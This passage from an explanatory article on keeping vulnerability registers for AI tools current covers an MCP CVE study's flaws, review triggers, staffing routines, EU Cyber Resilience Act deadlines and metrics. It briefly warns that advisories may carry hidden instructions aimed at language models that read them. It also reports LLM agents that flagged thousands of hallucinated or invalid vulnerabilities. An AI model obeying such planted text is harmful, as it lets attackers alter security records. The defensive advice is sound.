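| "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging | 72 | 36 |
| Mentioned the protocol only in passing | 8 | 28 |
| Incomplete or unconfirmed | 4 | 24 |

Of the 24 vulnerabilities left, 21 were high or critical in severity. Poor checking of input contributed to 18. Seven were command injection flaws.

The study often shows more about how hard it is to keep such a list than about the security of MCP. Two reviewers checked 30 excluded records to test the filter. The paper reports that both approved every exclusion, but it also gives their agreement as 96.7%, which means they disagreed on one. Even if both had approved all 30, up to six of the 84 records the filter removed could still have been wrongly excluded (at 95% confidence), which is a lot compared with a final list of 24.

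The list also has gaps. He et al. say it retains all known high-severity cases from public advisories, but it omits two critical flaws, CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-6514, that they mention in their own text and references. Girnus et al. counted 95 flaws in MCP servers for 2025, while this list has 17 with 2025 identifiers, even though it also covers client programs and development kits. Different definitions and classification errors may explain part of the difference.

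Dates cause another problem. The researchers had only a year for 20 of the 24 vulnerabilities, and their software converted it to 1 January. They warn that this produced a false peak of 14 vulnerabilities in January 2025, but treat the seven in January 2026 as a real burst. Their totals show that at most one of those 21 January entries has an exact date, so at least six of the seven from 2026 also had only a year. CVE records normally carry an exact publication time, which a register should copy directly.

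The paper describes CVE-2026-0621, a flaw in the protocol's TypeScript development kit, as affecting versions up to and including 1.25.1, but it recommends upgrading to 1.25.1. If the affected range is right, a team that followed the recommendation would close the item and stay vulnerable. Teams should check the project's advisory before recording a fixed version.

He et al. released software for "drift" audits but report no results from auditing records that changed after publication. The software seems to check whether the paper's figures still match its frozen dataset. The study therefore doesn't measure how often MCP records change. The closest evidence is the 11 discarded entries, 9% of the search results, but that count combines duplicates with records that CNAs had reserved or rejected. A team can measure the rate for its own products by saving each matched record and comparing it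 with the current version three months later.

### Events that should trigger a review

Many organisations review their registers on fixed dates, such as once a quarter. If important changes are spread evenly over the year, a quarterly review finds them about six weeks late on average. One Langflow flaw went from disclosure to the KEV catalogue in eight days. It is better to review an entry when something happens that could make it wrong:

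| Trigger | What may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| KEV listing | The likelihood | Set a new deadline that day and look for signs of a break-in |
| New product version | The list of open flaws | Read the running version from each device and match again |
| Changed permission, model or data connection | The impact | Ask the owner to rate the risk again |
| Advisory without a CVE identifier | The assumption that a scan would find the flaw | Add it under its GHSA identifier or the vendor's own number |
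| Change to a source record's versions, score or status | The match or its priority | Compare it with the saved copy |
| Expired acceptance | The reasons for waiting | Fix the problem, or have the owner renew the decision with new reasons |

Some review triggers need their own filters. OpenClaw's frequent releases would otherwise cause several reviews a week. A program can handle routine updates and notify a person only if an update fails, adds a permission or leaves a known flaw open. Changes to a record's links or date format don't need a review either.

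An expired acceptance is the only trigger that depends on the calendar, so it still works when the others fail. If an automatic feed breaks, entries stop changing, which looks the same as a quiet month. With an end date on every acceptance, someone still has to check those entries when the date arrives.

### A daily, weekly and quarterly routine

Triggers determine which entries to review, but somebody has to check that the triggers work. The routine below is for a medium-sized organisation. In a small one, the same person may do several of these jobs, but whoever accepts a risk should have authority over the system and its budget.

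| When | Task | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Import new and changed records, advisories and KEV listings, and match them to the inventory | Vulnerability analyst |
| Daily | Confirm urgent matches and set their deadlines | Vulnerability analyst |
| Weekly | Fix or escalate overdue items | Owner of each product |
| Weekly | Look for agents, MCP servers and permissions missing from the inventory | IT asset manager |
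| Weekly | Move items that meet the rules into the register | Security manager |
| Quarterly | Rate the open risks again and close those that no longer apply | Owner of each risk |
| Quarterly | Check a sample of dismissed alerts and closed items | Someone who didn't dismiss them |
| Quarterly | Combine the registers and report the largest risks | Enterprise risk manager |

The daily tasks need cover at weekends and on holidays. Under CISA's new directive, a US agency could have three days to fix a flaw listed on a Friday evening, and a team that first checked the list on Monday would have lost most of that time.

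Quinn and colleagues distinguish the risk owner, who is accountable for a risk, from a risk manager, who may handle the response day to day. With an AI tool such as OpenClaw, the head of engineering can own the risk and decide whether developers may keep using the tool, while an analyst tracks versions. If the register entry names only the analyst, nobody with the power to withdraw the tool has accepted the risk.

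### What automation does reliably

An ordinary script can safely do the parts of this routine that have one right answer. It can download records, compare them with saved copies, check for KEV listings and send a reminder when an acceptance expires. It can also compare version numbers well if the inventory is accurate. These tasks don't need a language model, and a script gives the same answer every time.

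Language models can help with judgements, such as whether "MCP" in a record refers to the protocol, but the evidence on their reliability is mixed. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI agent built on Google's Gemini to look for flaws in 19,000 open-source MCP repositories, and the agent reported 17,558. A second agent using the same model removed obvious hallucinations and kept just over 15,000, or more than 85%. An agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined a random sample of 2,287 of those and kept only 438, or 19%.

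The large drop shows that a second pass by the same model can be a weak check. It doesn't show whether Claude was right to discard the other 1,849 findings, because reviewers checked only the 438 it kept. At 20 minutes a finding, Claude's selection would cut the reviewers' work from 762 hours to 146, but the saving is worth little if the discarded findings include serious flaws. The agents were searching source code, which is harder than sorting published CVE records, so they could be more accurate on a vulnerability queue.

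Lbath and colleagues found a similarly wide range across language-model systems that look for flaws. The best were as precise as experts, while others sent maintainers many invalid reports. Of the 15 defensive measures they graded, those built on language models had been measured the least, and established secure-design practices were the best supported.

A language model can reasonably suggest a category, summarise an advisory or put likely duplicates side by side. It shouldn't close an item, lower a rating or accept a risk without a person's approval. Advisories, like CVE descriptions, can contain hidden instructions, so a model that reads them should have no permission to change the register.

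A team can test such a system on its own data. If someone checks 60 randomly chosen items that the model dismissed and finds no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among dismissed items is below 5%. The check takes two hours at two minutes per item, and the team needs to repeat it whenever the provider changes the model.

### Reporting deadlines in the European Union

Some companies also need accurate records to meet legal deadlines. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which covers most software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives 11 September 2026 as the date from which manufacturers must report two kinds of event. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated on 15 October, the duty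 is in force and the reporting platform is open. The deadlines are:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

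The duty applies to manufacturers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. A hospital that only uses an AI assistant doesn't have to report under this law, but the company that makes the assistant may have to. Open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support a project over the long term, don't have to report until 11 December 2027, when the Act's other main obligations for manufacturers also start.

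According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a manufacturer's duty to report continues even after it stops supporting a product, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. A manufacturer that knew about an attack before 11 September doesn't have to report it retrospectively, but if it learns of one now, it must report it even when the flaw is years old. It must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, so customers need a place in their queue for notices that may arrive before any CVE record exists.

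### When the clock starts

According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance from July, the 24-hour reporting period starts when an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that a vulnerability is being exploited in the manufacturer's own product. A new CVE record doesn't start it by itself. For a flaw in a component, the manufacturer has to check whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether anyone is exploiting it there.

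Suppose a company sells an application built on Langflow, and CISA adds a Langflow flaw to the KEV catalogue on Monday morning. The company has to investigate without delay, but the listing only shows that attackers have exploited Langflow somewhere. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, its engineers find evidence of an attack on their own product. The early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. If the company releases a fix the following Monday, the final report is due within 14 days of the release. The company therefore needs its own record of when it received the signal, when it became reasonably certain and when the fix became available, because the CVE record doesn't include these times.

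Hosted AI makes it harder to tell what counts as part of a product. According to SCHUTZWERK, remote processing counts if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. By that test, a chat app probably includes its maker's own model server but not a model rented from another company. The maker still has to assess the rented model as a dependency.

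Companies can't rely on the platform to track their deadlines. ENISA explains that its 72-hour counter currently shows a due time 48 hours after the early warning, regardless of when the company became aware. If a company sends the warning after two hours, the deadline shown is 22 hours too early. If it sends the warning late, after 30 hours, the deadline shown is six hours too late. The platform has no counter for the final report on an exploited vulnerability. It also has no API, so someone has to enter each notification by hand.

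Under the guidance, manufacturers can consider a product's intended use and users, but they can't justify leaving a danger in place by their own tolerance for risk alone. A manufacturer could therefore mark a risk "accepted" in its register and still not meet the Act's security requirements when they take effect in 2027.

How companies report cyber incidents could still change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position on simplifying this reporting. The position would replace a proposed single EU entry point with one in each member state, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks with the European Parliament had not begun, so companies should keep to the current deadlines.

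Organisations that only use AI can face other reporting deadlines. If an agent leaks personal data, EU data protection law may give the organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities, and operators of essential services have separate duties under the EU's NIS 2 directive. The register should name the person who decides which of these apply, because there will be little time to work that out during an incident.

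### Measuring whether the register is current

The most direct measure is how far the register lags behind its sources. For each linked record, the lag is zero if someone has checked it since its last material change. Otherwise, it is the number of days since that change. A team should report the longest lag alongside the median, because the median can be low even when one record is long overdue for a check. For example, if five records have lags of 0, 0, 1, 6 and 45 days, the median is one day.

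Other useful measures are:

- the time from a KEV listing to a decision by the owner
- the number of items arriving and finished each month
- the share of acceptances past their end date
- the share of devices whose running version the team has read in the past week
- the error rate in the quarterly sample of dismissed alerts.

NIST recommends setting thresholds for such indicators in advance, so that crossing one leads to a review of the controls. For example, if more items arrive than are finished for two months in a row, the security manager has to add hours or reduce the number of products. Without an agreed threshold, people can easily dismiss a growing backlog as the result of a busy month.

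Review dates can make a neglected register look current, because a script can mark every entry "reviewed" without anyone checking them. The person checking the quarterly sample should pick a few entries, look up the running version and the vendor's latest advisory for each, and decide whether the recorded decision still makes sense.
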